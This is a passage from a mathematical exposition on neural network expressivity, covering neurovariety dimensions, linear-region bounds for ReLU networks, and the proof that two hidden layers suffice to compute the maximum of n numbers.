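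The condition r ≥ 2m − 1 is sufficient but not necessary. The architecture (2, 3, 2, 1) has 14 weights and five hidden units, so its expected dimension is nine. With fourth powers in the first hidden layer and cubes in the second, its dimension is nine, although the condition would require fifth powers in the first layer. With cubes in both layers, the dimension drops to eight. Each of the two units in the second layer then receives a cubic polynomial in x and y, which has four coefficients. We can absorb the output weights into these polynomials, so eight numbers determine the function.

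The same count applies to the larger network (4, 16, 10, 1) with cubes. Its expected dimension is 208, but ten cubic polynomials in four variables have only 200 coefficients, and Massarenti and Mella compute a dimension of 200. By the same count, (2, m, 2, 1) is defective when the first power is below 3m/2 − 1, provided the second power is large enough. Any threshold on the powers alone that guarantees the expected dimension must therefore grow at least in proportion to the width.

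If the activation mixes several powers, the rescalings no longer preserve the function. For example, αt + (αt)² is not a multiple of t + t² unless α is 0 or 1. Shahverdi and colleagues prove that for almost every polynomial activation of high enough degree, the dimension equals the number of weights, provided the network has at least two inputs and at least two units per hidden layer. Their explicit bound on the degree is about 2.8 trillion for two hidden layers of three units, but they expect the true threshold to be far lower.

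### The smallest widths that fill the space

A filling architecture is minimal if it stops filling the space whenever any hidden layer loses a unit. Dao and Rodriguez list all the minimal ones with two inputs, one output and up to six hidden layers of squaring units:

| Hidden layers | Coefficients of the output | Minimal widths of the hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2, 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 3, 3, 2 |
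| 4 | 17 | 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| 5 | 33 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 2 |
| 6 | 65 | 13 possibilities, including 3, 4, 5, 4, 6, 4 |

With three or more hidden layers, the first must have at least three units. If it had two, the rest of the network would compute a polynomial in two variables, of half the total degree. With k hidden layers, this polynomial has 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 coefficients, and the first layer adds four weights, two of them redundant. For k ≥ 3, the total of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 3 is less than the required 2ᵏ + 1, however wide the later layers are. Kileel and colleagues prove more generally that, for n ≥ 2 inputs and powers of at least two, a layer of 2n − 2 units at any fixed position prevents a sufficiently deep network from filling its space.

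Kileel and colleagues conjectured that the widths of a minimal architecture always rise to a maximum and then fall, as they did in every case they computed. Dao and Rodriguez disproved the conjecture with the widths 3, 4, 5, 4, 6, 4. They chose whole-number weights and computed the rank of the matrix of derivatives modulo 101, which was 65, the dimension of the space. Working modulo a prime can lower the rank but never raise it, so this proves that the architecture fills its space.

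They then showed that removing any one hidden unit makes the dimension too small. Suppose the fourth hidden layer has three units instead of four. These units receive three polynomials of degree 8 in x and y, with 27 coefficients in total. The rest of the network computes a polynomial of degree 4 in the squares of these three, which has 15 coefficients. The rest of the network can offset a rescaling of each of the three polynomials, so the dimension is at most 27 + 15 − 3 = 39. Similar arguments show that the dimension is at most 63 when the unit is removed from any of the other five layers.

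Dao and Rodriguez also prove that the conjecture holds for one or two hidden layers. It fails for three, and a counterexample is the network with two inputs, hidden widths 6, 5 and 38, one output and sixth-power units.

A neurovariety's dimension is often much easier to find than its equations. With squaring as the activation, the neurovariety of (4, 6, 4, 1) has one dimension fewer than the 35-dimensional space containing it, so a single equation defines it. Dao and Rodriguez note that this equation has degree 38,475, compared with degree 3 for (3, 2, 1).

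### Weight sharing

So far, the weights could vary independently, but convolutional networks use the same weights in many places. Suppose the inputs are n numbers arranged in a circle, and each unit in a layer applies the same list of n weights, called a filter, starting from its own position. Moving all the inputs one place around the circle then moves all the outputs one place. A group convolutional network generalizes this from the rotations of a circle to any finite group G of symmetries. For each element of G, the network has one input, one output and one unit in each hidden layer. Each weight matrix contains only |G| different numbers, where |G| is the number of elements of G.

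Hendi, Persson and Larfors (2026), in *The Geometry of Polynomial Group Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove that with L filters, and hence L − 1 hidden layers, the class has dimension

L(|G| − 1) + 1

for any power r ≥ 2. There are L|G| weights, and each hidden layer allows only one rescaling, since all its units share a filter. Subtracting L − 1 rescalings gives the formula. Neither the power nor the structure of the group matters, only its size. With 100 positions on a circle and two hidden layers, the dimension is 298. The fully connected architecture with the same layers has dimension 29,800.

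The theorems for fully connected networks do not imply this formula, because they hold for almost all weights, and the weights that obey the sharing rule form such a small subset that all of them could be exceptions. Hendi and colleagues therefore proved separately that rescalings are the only continuous changes that preserve the function. They also proved that almost every function determines its filters up to rescaling and the choice of a group element for each hidden layer. On the circle, this choice shifts one filter by some number of places and the next filter back by the same number. If the activation is the first power instead of a higher one, all the filters combine into a single filter, and the dimension is |G| at any depth.

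Weight sharing can also exclude functions without lowering the dimension. Take two inputs, the group that swaps them, and one hidden layer of squaring units. With filters (s, t) and (v, w), the first output is

v(sx + ty)² + w(tx + sy)²,

and the second is the same with x and y swapped. The formula gives dimension 3, which is the dimension of the whole space of quadratic forms ax² + by² + dxy. But a + b = (v + w)(s² + t²) and d = 2st(v + w), so |d| can never exceed |a + b|. The network therefore cannot compute xy, for which d = 1 and a + b = 0. Without weight sharing, two squaring units can compute it as ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

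## How width and depth limit the number of linear pieces

A finite list of coefficients specifies the function of a network with a polynomial activation. ReLU networks have no such list, because their functions consist of linear pieces that can vary in number, position and shape. But the architecture limits the number of pieces, so counting a function's pieces can show that a network cannot compute it.

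### Straight creases and bent ones

A ReLU unit is active at an input if its weighted sum is positive there. A unit in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, where its output has a crease. With two inputs, the crease is a straight line.

In later layers, a unit's weighted sum is itself a piecewise linear function of the inputs, so its crease can bend wherever it meets a crease from an earlier layer. For example, four first-layer units can compute |x| and |y|, and a second-layer unit can use these to compute ReLU(1 − |x| − |y|), whose graph is a pyramid. The weighted sum is zero along the sides of a square with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), so the crease is a closed curve that bends at each axis. A crease can also have several separate parts. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam,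 2017) gives a one-input example, the unit ReLU(4·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(1 − x) − 3), which switches at both x = −½ and x = ½.

An activation region is a set of inputs at which the same units are active. We can ignore regions with no interior. The network's function is affine on each activation region, but neighbouring regions may share an affine function, so there can be fewer linear pieces than activation regions.

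Definitions of a linear piece also differ. The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−y) − ReLU(x − y) is zero on two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin. It has six pieces if the quadrants count separately and five if they count as one. *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²* (2025) describes a function with 7, 8 or 10 pieces, depending on whether pieces must be connected or convex. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) compares six definitions from the literature. Those that depend only on the function never give more pieces than the network has activation regions, so an upper bound on activation regions also limits the number of pieces under each of these definitions.

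### The maximum for one hidden layer

For one hidden layer of w units on n inputs, we need the largest number R(w, n) of regions into which w hyperplanes can divide n-dimensional space. Adding the hyperplanes one at a time, as in the argument for Cover's bound but now in the space of inputs, gives

R(w, n) = R(w − 1, n) + R(w − 1, n − 1).

Since R(0, n) = R(w, 0) = 1, Pascal's rule for binomials gives

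R(w, n) = C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, n).

Four units on two inputs give at most 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions. Drawing the lines one at a time produces 2, 4, 7 and then 11 regions. The fourth line adds four because it crosses the other three, so it passes through four regions and splits each in two. Hyperplanes in general position reach the maximum. If no output weight is zero, the output bends along every hyperplane, and each region is a separate linear piece.

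The four-unit network therefore cannot compute any function of two inputs with 12 or more pieces. It may also be unable to compute a function with fewer pieces. The pyramid has only five pieces, but no network with one hidden layer can compute it, however wide the layer is. In such a network, the slope changes by the same amount along the whole of each line, whereas the pyramid's creases stop at its corners.

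For a function of one input, the number of linear pieces nearly determines whether a network with one hidden layer can compute it. With w ≥ 2 hidden units, the network can compute every piecewise linear function with at most w pieces, and none with more than w + 1.

### Folding an interval

Additional layers can produce far more pieces with the same number of units. On the interval from 0 to 1, let

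T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

The tent map T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Because T(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1 on each half, T(T(x)) traces a complete tent on each half and has four linear pieces. Each further application of T folds the interval in half again and doubles the number of pieces, so applying T k times gives 2ᵏ pieces from 2k units, two in each of k hidden layers.

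In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one corner. A function with 2ᵏ pieces has 2ᵏ − 1 corners, so such a network needs at least that many units to compute it. For k = 10, that is at least 1,023 units, compared with 20 in the deep network.

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used this folded tent map to prove that the advantage survives even if the shallow network may make mistakes. (His version adds a ReLU around each T, which makes it zero outside the interval and doubles the number of layers.) Take the 1,024 points 0, 1/1024, 2/1024 and so on, and label them alternately 0 and 1. The ten-fold tent map takes exactly these values. Now suppose a network with one hidden layer of 100 units labels each point by whether its output is at least ½:

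1. The network's function has at most 101 pieces. By Telgarsky's count, its label is constant on each of at most 202 intervals.
2. At most 404 points lie in intervals that contain only one or two of them. At least 620 points therefore lie in intervals with three or more.
3. The correct labels alternate, so at least a third of the points in each of these longer intervals get the wrong label.

The network therefore mislabels at least 207 of the points.

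Depth reduces the number of units needed, but this advantage depends on steep slopes. The tent map T composed with itself ten times has slopes of ±1,024. If we shrink T to less than half its height, its output stays within the rising half of the next tent, so composing it with itself adds no corners. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that the advantage disappears if network size is measured by a norm of the weights rather than the number of units.

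### Bounds for any number of inputs

Folding also works with several inputs. The map from (x, y) to (|x|, |y|) folds the plane along both axes, so any pattern that later layers produce in one quadrant appears in all four. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) divide each layer into n groups of units, one for each input. A group of p units can fold its input into p segments that all map onto the interval from 0 to 1. Together, the groups map pⁿ small cubes onto the same unit cube. The last hidden layer divides this cube with hyperplanes in general position, and the resulting pattern appears in every small cube.

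With hidden layers of widths w₁, …, wₖ, all at least n, the network can therefore compute a function with at least

⌊w₁/n⌋ⁿ · … · ⌊wₖ₋₁/n⌋ⁿ · [C(wₖ, 0) + … + C(wₖ, n)]

pieces, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Serra and colleagues improve this bound when every width is at least 3n, by adding 1 to each rounded number before raising it to the power n.

Within one activation region of the earlier layers, the weighted sum of each unit in the next layer is an affine function of the input, so the unit's crease lies on a single hyperplane. A layer of w units can therefore divide the region into at most R(w, n) parts. The product of these numbers over all layers is an upper bound on the total number of linear pieces.

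Serra and colleagues sharpen the product by keeping track of lost dimensions. Where only two units of a layer are active, the layer's output varies in at most two directions, and later layers can divide that region only as they would divide a plane. Where no unit is active, the output is constant and later layers cannot divide the region at all. The resulting upper bound is the sum of

C(w₁, j₁) · C(w₂, j₂) · … · C(wₖ, jₖ)

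over all lists of whole numbers j₁, …, jₖ in which no j exceeds n or the width of its own layer, and the j's of any two layers add up to at most the width of the earlier one.

The table shows the largest possible number of pieces for 18 hidden units in different arrangements. Where two numbers appear, the true maximum lies between them.

| Widths of the hidden layers | 1 input | 2 inputs | 18 inputs |
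|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 19 | 172 | 262,144 |
| 9, 9 | 100 | 1,150 to 2,116 | at most 155,382 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 343 | 5,632 to 10,648 | at most 96,753 |

With one input, Serra and colleagues prove that the maximum number of pieces for layers of widths w₁, …, wₖ is exactly (w₁ + 1) · … · (wₖ + 1) if every layer has at least three units. With two inputs, no network with widths 6, 6, 6 can compute a function with more than 10,648 pieces, but one can compute a function with at least 5,632. A single hidden layer would need at least 106 units to compute that function, if it could compute it at all. With 18 inputs, a single layer of 18 units can produce more pieces than three layers of six. Every combination of active and inactive units can occur in the single layer, giving 2¹⁸ pieces, while in the deeper network inactive units in the early layers limit what the later ones can divide.

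Hinz and van de Geer (2018), in *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds*, tighten the upper bounds further by counting regions separately according to how many input dimensions the network preserves in each. They derive the earlier bounds as special cases. When the input and all k hidden layers have the same odd width n, their bound grows with k like 2^(k(n−1)). For n = 3, each layer multiplies the bound by about 4, compared with 8 from simply counting combinations of active units.

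Xie, Chen and Li (2020), in *A General Computational Framework to Measure the Expressiveness of Complex Networks*, improve the count within each layer. For a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of four units, the bound of Serra and colleagues is 11 · 11 = 121, which assumes that at least two first-layer units are active in each of the 11 regions. In fact, at least one region has only one active unit. Four lines in general position leave eight unbounded regions in opposite pairs, and the units active in one region of a pair are exactly those inactive in the other. Neighbouring regions differ in whether one unit is active, so some unbounded region has one or three active units. If it has three, its opposite has one. The second layer can divide a region with one active unit into at most five parts, which lowers the bound to 10 · 11 + 5 = 115.

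For deep ReLU networks with more than one input, the upper and lower bounds on the maximum number of linear pieces still differ in general. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) still cites Serra and colleagues for these bounds and for the exact result with one input.

### Why a function with few enough pieces may still be out of reach

The pieces that folding produces cannot vary independently. In the ten-fold tent map, one unit of the last hidden layer switches where its input from the earlier layers crosses ½, which happens at 512 values of x. Changing that unit's bias therefore moves 512 corners at once. Montúfar and colleagues call this an "intrinsic rigidity".

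Specifying an arbitrary piecewise linear function with 1,024 pieces on the interval takes 2,048 numbers: the positions of its 1,023 corners and the heights at those corners and the two ends. The network with ten hidden layers of two units has only 61 weights and biases. It can therefore compute almost none of the functions with 1,024 pieces, even though it can produce that many pieces.

Functions with many pieces are also unusual within the class. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) finds that when a network's weights produce close to the maximum number of pieces, a small random change to the weights removes most of them. For a network with one input and random weights, the average number of pieces in an interval grows only in proportion to the number of units and the length of the interval.

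### How the regions fit together

Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that activation regions have on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, whatever its width and depth. Two regions are neighbours if they share a face with one dimension fewer than the input space, not just a corner. The theorem holds for almost all weights, excluding coincidences such as three creases meeting at one point in the plane.

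The proof adds the creases one unit at a time, layer by layer. With two inputs, a new crease that passes through p regions splits each of them, adding p regions and p borders. It also splits every old border it crosses. It crosses at most p of these, and exactly p only if it closes up on itself. Each crease therefore adds at most 2p borders, so there are never more than twice as many borders as regions. Each border makes two regions neighbours, so a region has at most four neighbours on average. For n inputs, induction on the dimension gives at most n times as many borders as regions, and so an average of at most 2n neighbours. Four lines in general position have 11 regions and 16 borders, an average of about 2.9 neighbours.

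The linear pieces of the function can have more neighbours than this. One example is the maximum of the planes tangent to the graph of x² + y² above the points of a large triangular grid. Its pieces are mostly hexagons with six neighbours each. A ReLU network can compute this function, but unless its weights are among the exceptions, it must also have boundaries between activation regions where the output does not bend. So the theorem limits how a network can build a function but does not by itself exclude any function from the class.

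Gaines and Bi also bound how many borders one must cross to get from any region to any other. With k hidden layers of width at most w, the number is at most (w + 1)ᵏ, regardless of the number of inputs, because along a straight path the network acts as a network with one input, which has at most (w + 1)ᵏ regions. For networks with five inputs and four hidden layers of 16 units, trained on artificial data, Gaines and Bi found about five million regions on average. The average number of neighbours was 9.80, just below the limit of 10, and the longest distance between regions was about 71 borders, far below the bound of 83,521.

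### How hard it is to count the pieces

The upper bounds are easy to compute from the widths, but counting the pieces of a particular network's function is hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that an exact count is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem, even with one hidden layer. Counting the regions that a set of hyperplanes creates is already this hard, and they build a network, with one unit per hyperplane, that has exactly those regions as its pieces.

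Deciding whether the function has more than one piece is easy for one hidden layer. It is enough to group the units that share a hyperplane and check whether their creases cancel. With two hidden layers, the same question is NP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula in n yes/no variables into a network:

1. For each clause of the formula, a first-layer unit returns 1 if the inputs are 0s and 1s that violate the clause, and 0 if they satisfy it.
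2. Other first-layer units compute a function that is zero when every input is 0 or 1, and negative everywhere else.
3. A single second-layer unit subtracts the clause units' values from this function, adds 1/(n + 1) and applies ReLU.

The output is positive only near combinations of 0s and 1s that satisfy every clause. If the formula has no solution, the network computes the zero function, which has one piece. Otherwise, the function it computes has at least two pieces.

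Stargalla and colleagues show that for networks with three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to estimate the number of connected pieces to within a factor that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their construction also shows that deciding whether two networks compute different functions is NP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers above one. For networks with one hidden layer, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time.

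## Why two hidden layers suffice for ReLU networks of unlimited width

Counting linear pieces can rule out a function only when the widths are fixed, because a single hidden layer of unlimited width can produce any number of pieces. A network without hidden layers still computes only an affine function. One hidden layer adds some of the other piecewise linear functions, and two hidden layers are enough for all of them.

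### A function that needs two hidden layers

The function max(0, x, y) is 0 when x and y are both negative, and otherwise equals the larger of the two. It has three linear pieces, which meet along three creases that end at the origin: the negative half of the x-axis, the negative half of the y-axis, and the half-line where x = y > 0.

A network with one hidden layer, however wide, cannot compute a function such as max(0, x, y), for the same reason that it cannot compute the pyramid. The slope of its output has to change by the same amount along the whole of each line where it changes. As x increases through 0, max(0, x, y) changes from 0 to x where y is negative, so its slope in the x-direction rises from 0 to 1. Where y is positive, the function equals y on both sides of the line x = 0, so the slope does not change.

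One hidden layer also cannot compute the maximum of three or more numbers, since setting all but two of them to 0 gives max(0, x, y). *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (Ruess, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to a 2017 report by Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu. Two hidden layers are enough for max(0, x, y), because the first can compute max(x, y) and the second can apply ReLU to it.

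### Reducing every function to a maximum

In 2005 Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun proved that every piecewise linear function of n variables is a sum of finitely many terms of the form

± max(A₁, …, Aₙ₊₁),

where A₁, …, Aₙ₊₁ are affine functions that may differ from term to term. For example, max(|x|, |y|) is the maximum of the four functions x, −x, y and −y. It has two variables, so maxima of three functions should be enough, and indeed

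max(|x|, |y|) = max(x, −x, y) + max(x, −x, −y) − max(x, −x).

If y ≥ 0, the first term on the right is max(|x|, |y|), and the other two are |x| and −|x|, which cancel. If y < 0, the first two terms swap roles.

The Wang–Sun theorem reduces a question about all piecewise linear functions of n variables to a question about one function, the maximum of n + 1 numbers. If networks with k hidden layers can compute this maximum, then networks with k hidden layers can compute any piecewise linear function of n variables. The larger network contains one maximum network for each term of the sum, placed side by side. The affine functions A₁, …, Aₙ₊₁ in each term merge into the weights of the first hidden layer, and the output unit adds or subtracts the results. The combined network is wider but still has k hidden layers.

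The obvious way to compute the maximum of many numbers is a knockout tournament, in which one hidden layer takes the maximum of each pair, the next compares the winners, and so on. For n + 1 numbers, this takes ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The same number of layers therefore suffices for every piecewise linear function of n variables, which means two layers for two or three variables, three layers for four to seven, and ten layers for a thousand.

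### From a conjecture about depth to a theorem

In 2021 Christoph Hertrich, Amitabh Basu and two colleagues conjectured that no network, whatever its width, can compute the maximum with fewer hidden layers than the tournament uses. Several researchers proved this for networks with restricted weights, such as integer weights. The smallest open case was the maximum of five numbers, for which the tournament uses three hidden layers. In 2025 Egor Bakaev and colleagues refuted the conjecture by constructing a network that computes that maximum with two.

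Ruess and colleagues extended this to twelve numbers in July 2026, with a computer search. Their candidates had the form max(A, B), where A and B are sums of equally many pairwise maxima, such as max(x₁, x₂) + max(x₃, x₄). Two hidden layers can compute any combination of such terms. The difficulty is to find a combination that equals the maximum everywhere, and Ruess and colleagues turned this into a system of linear equations:

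1. The maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, so they summed each candidate over all reorderings. It is then enough to check an identity on inputs with x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ.
2. On such inputs, each pairwise maximum is just the input with the larger index. Every candidate becomes a linear function plus ReLU units applied to linear functions.
3. The identity holds if the ReLU terms cancel and the linear terms add up to xₙ. Each requirement is a linear equation in the unknown coefficients.

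For twelve numbers, the search started from about 12.3 million candidates and had to cancel about 1.5 million different ReLU terms. The solution uses 16,536 of the candidates. For five numbers, three of 131 candidates were enough. Wang and Basu independently found different solutions for five to eight numbers and published them in August 2026 in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*.

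Ruess and colleagues lacked the computing resources to handle thirteen numbers, but nothing suggested that solutions stopped at twelve. They conjectured that two hidden layers always suffice. In October 2026, Brunck and colleagues proved the conjecture in two different ways. They also report two concurrent proofs, one by Jakob Paul Zimmermann and one by Surya Tallavarjula and Seyed Ali Rastegar.

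AI models contributed substantially to these proofs. Brunck and colleagues planned a direct proof that would cut a polytope into pyramids, as in the proof for five numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out small cases, identified patterns in the solutions and proposed the central constructions. Claude Code, using the same model, translated the direct proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. ChatGPT models supplied two of the main steps of the other proof, which uses homological algebra. Zimmermann obtained the results in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026) by searching for proofs in Lean with Claude Code and Codex.

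### Maxima as polytopes

The direct proof translates functions into shapes. By the Wang–Sun theorem, it only has to construct a network that computes the maximum of n numbers, and this network doesn't need biases. If a network computes the maximum, then evaluating it at tx and dividing the output by t also gives the maximum, for every t > 0. This is equivalent to dividing every bias by t, so as t grows, the biases approach zero while the function stays the same.

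A linear function a·x corresponds to the point a whose coordinates are its coefficients. A maximum of several linear functions corresponds to a polytope, the smallest convex shape containing their points. Conversely, the function that belongs to a polytope P is the largest value of p·x over all points p of P, which mathematicians call the support function of P. Operations on functions then become operations on polytopes:

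| Functions | Polytopes |
|---|---|
| max(a·x, b·x) | the segment from a to b |
| the sum of two support functions | all sums of a point of P and a point of Q |
| the maximum of two support functions | the smallest convex shape containing P and Q |
| a support function times a positive number | P scaled by that number |

Subtraction has no such counterpart, but we can move negative terms to the other side of an equation and compare sums of polytopes.

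The maximum of n numbers is the support function of a simplex Δ with n corners, one at distance 1 along each coordinate axis. Δ is a triangle for n = 3 and a tetrahedron for n = 4. To compute the maximum with two hidden layers, we have to build Δ from shapes whose support functions two hidden layers can compute.

One hidden layer produces sums of segments and differences between such sums. In a sum of segments, every edge has a parallel edge of equal length on the opposite side. A triangle has an edge on one side and only a corner on the other. Adding segments adds the same length to both sides, so it can't remove this imbalance. This is the geometric form of the earlier obstruction to computing max(0, x, y) with one hidden layer.

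The second hidden layer can join two sums of segments into one convex shape. Brunck and colleagues use only the simplest case, in which one of the two is a single point. The function

max(c·x, max(a₁·x, b₁·x) + … + max(aₖ·x, bₖ·x))

then belongs to a pyramid with apex c. If the segments point in independent directions, its base is a parallelepiped, a slanted box. Brunck and colleagues call such a pyramid a "paramid". For example, max(z, |x| + |y|) belongs to a pyramid with apex (0, 0, 1) and a square base with corners (±1, ±1, 0). The first hidden layer computes |x| and |y|, and the second compares their sum with z.

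A tetrahedron is not a paramid, since none of its faces is a parallelogram. The proof therefore builds it from several paramids, some with negative coefficients.

### Cutting a polytope into pieces

Suppose a flat cut divides a polytope P into P₁ and P₂, which share the cross-section C. Their support functions satisfy

h(P) = h(P₁) + h(P₂) − h(C).

To see why, fix x and suppose that p·x is largest at a point a of P₁. Let b be a point of P₂ where p·x is largest within P₂. The value of p·x never falls along the line segment from b to a, and this segment passes through C. So C contains a point where p·x is at least as large as at b, which means that h(P₂) and h(C) are equal at x. They cancel, leaving h(P₁), which equals h(P) at x.

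The identity for max(|x|, |y|) comes from such a cut. This function is the support function of the square with corners (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). Cutting the square along its horizontal diagonal gives two triangles, and the identity adds their support functions and subtracts that of the diagonal.

With more pieces, the formula becomes an inclusion–exclusion sum. More generally, suppose each polytope in a collection has a coefficient, and at every point the coefficients of the polytopes containing it add up to zero. Then the combination of their support functions with the same coefficients is zero. If the coefficients fail to cancel only along boundaries between pieces, the combination equals a sum of support functions of lower-dimensional polytopes.

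The proof handles these lower-dimensional terms by induction on n. The simplex Δ has dimension n − 1. We can cut a polytope of dimension n − 2 or less into simplices with at most n − 1 corners, so its support function is a combination of maxima of at most n − 1 linear functions. By the induction hypothesis, two hidden layers can compute those maxima, so the network can compute the lower-dimensional terms in parallel with everything else, which makes it wider but not deeper. Each step of the induction therefore needs to build Δ only up to such terms.

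### Cutting the enlarged simplex by signs

Enlarging Δ by a factor of n and moving its centre to the origin gives the set of all points y = (y₁, …, yₙ) whose coordinates sum to zero and are all at least −1. The planes y₁ = 0, …, yₙ = 0 cut this set into regions, one for each choice of which coordinates are positive.

For n = 3, the enlarged simplex is a triangle with corners (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). The three lines where a coordinate is zero pass through its centre and cut it into three small triangles, where two coordinates are positive, and three parallelograms, where only one is. Each small triangle is a translated copy of Δ.

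The same happens for every n. A region with n − 1 positive coordinates is a translated copy of Δ. Translating a polytope only adds a linear function to its support function, so the region's support function is the maximum, up to lower-dimensional terms. A region with fewer positive coordinates is a sum of smaller simplices, one for each negative coordinate. In the plane, these simplices are segments, so their sums are parallelograms. In general, each simplex has at most n − 1 corners, so the region counts as a lower-dimensional term even though it has full dimension.

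Any weighted sum of the regions is therefore a multiple of the maximum, up to lower-dimensional terms. It remains to find a weighted sum of paramids for which this multiple is nonzero.

### Walks that behave like a thermostat

Pick one coordinate y_v and let t = −y_v. The other n − 1 coordinates add up to t, so taken in any order, they are the steps of a walk along the number line from 0 to t.

For a given order, each paramid comes from choosing one of two conditions for every step after the first:

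- the position condition: before the step, the walk is between 0 and t
- the fall condition: the step goes down, by at most t

The paramid consists of all points y that satisfy the chosen conditions and have t between 0 and 1. Each of the n − 2 conditions confines one number to an interval of length t, and these numbers together with t determine y, so the points with a fixed t form a parallelepiped. Its side lengths are proportional to t, and it shrinks to a single point, the apex, at t = 0.

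Now give a paramid the coefficient −1 if it uses the position condition an odd number of times, and 1 otherwise. Take a typical point y with t between 0 and 1, fix an order, and add up the coefficients of all paramids that contain y:

- If the walk is between 0 and t and the next step is a fall of less than t, both conditions hold. The paramids then come in pairs that differ only in the condition for this step. Their signs are opposite, so everything cancels.
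- If the walk is between 0 and t and the next step is a rise, only the position condition holds, which contributes a factor of −1.
- If the walk is above t, the position condition fails, so the sum is zero unless the next step is a fall of less than t.
- If the walk is below 0, the next step must again be a fall. The walk then never gets back up to t, where it has to end, so the sum is zero.

The only remaining possibility is a fall of more than t from a position between 0 and t, which leads below 0, where the walk fails. The surviving walks are those that rise whenever they are below t and fall whenever they are above it, always by less than t. Brunck and colleagues call them thermostat walks.

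For the point y = (0.9, 0.6, −0.2, −0.5, −0.8), choosing the last coordinate gives t = 0.8. The order 0.9, −0.2, 0.6, −0.5 takes the walk from 0 to 0.9, 0.7, 1.3 and 0.8, and every step follows the thermostat rule. The order 0.6, −0.2, 0.9, −0.5 breaks the rule at the second step, where the walk falls from 0.6 although it is still below 0.8.

A thermostat walk exists only if every fall is smaller than t, so y_v must be the smallest coordinate of y. In that case, we can list the positive coordinates in any order and the negative ones, apart from y_v, in any order. The thermostat rule then determines how to merge the two lists. The required step is always available, because the remaining steps have to bring the walk to t. With s positive coordinates, there are therefore s! · (n − 1 − s)! thermostat walks. Each walk has a factor of −1 for every rise after the first, so it contributes (−1)ˢ⁻¹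 to the sum. In the example, four of the 24 orders are thermostat walks, and the sum is −4.

Finally, add up the sums for all choices of v. At almost every point of the enlarged simplex, only the smallest coordinate contributes, and outside it none does. The total is

(−1)ˢ⁻¹ · s! · (n − 1 − s)!,

which depends only on the number of positive coordinates. It is therefore constant on each region, so the paramids add up to a weighted sum of the regions.

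Up to lower-dimensional terms, only the n regions with s = n − 1 matter. Each has weight (−1)ⁿ · (n − 1)! and contributes one copy of the maximum, so together they give (−1)ⁿ · n! copies. Dividing by this number gives

max(x₁, …, xₙ) = ((−1)ⁿ / n!) · (signed sum of the paramids' support functions) + lower-dimensional terms.

Two hidden layers can compute every paramid's support function, and by induction they can compute the lower-dimensional terms. This completes the proof.

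All weights in this construction can be fractions, and Brunck and colleagues show that the number of digits needed to write them grows only polynomially with n. Because the construction divides by n!, the weights are generally not integers. The 2021 conjecture does hold for networks with integer weights.

### The construction for three numbers

For n = 3, each walk has two steps, so there is only one condition to choose. With three choices of v, two orders and two possible conditions, there are 12 pyramids. Each is a triangle, because its base is a segment.

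Take v = 3, so that t = −y₃:

| Order of the steps | Condition on the second step | Corners of the triangle | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁, y₂ | fall | (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, −1), (2, −1, −1) | 1 |
| y₂, y₁ | fall | (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) | 1 |
| y₁, y₂ | position | (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) | −1 |
| y₂, y₁ | position | (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) | −1 |

The triangles in the first two rows are halves of two different parallelograms. The last two rows both give the small triangle where only y₃ is negative, and their coefficients add up to −2. The other choices of v give the missing halves of the parallelograms and the other two small triangles. In the total, each parallelogram has coefficient 1 and each small triangle has coefficient −2, which matches the general formula.

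The small triangle where y₃ is negative has the support function

max(0, x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₃) = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) − x₃.

The parallelogram where only y₁ is positive has the support function ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₃). The diagonal shared by its two halves adds ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − x₃) to the sum. One hidden layer can compute all of these ReLU terms. The signed sum of the 12 triangles' support functions is therefore −6 · max(x₁, x₂, x₃) plus such terms, and subtracting them and dividing by −6 gives the maximum.

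For three numbers the construction is unnecessary, since the triangle Δ is already a paramid. For four numbers Δ is a tetrahedron, which is not a paramid, but a tournament also needs only two hidden layers. From five numbers on, the construction uses fewer layers than the tournament.

### A proof by filling in boundaries

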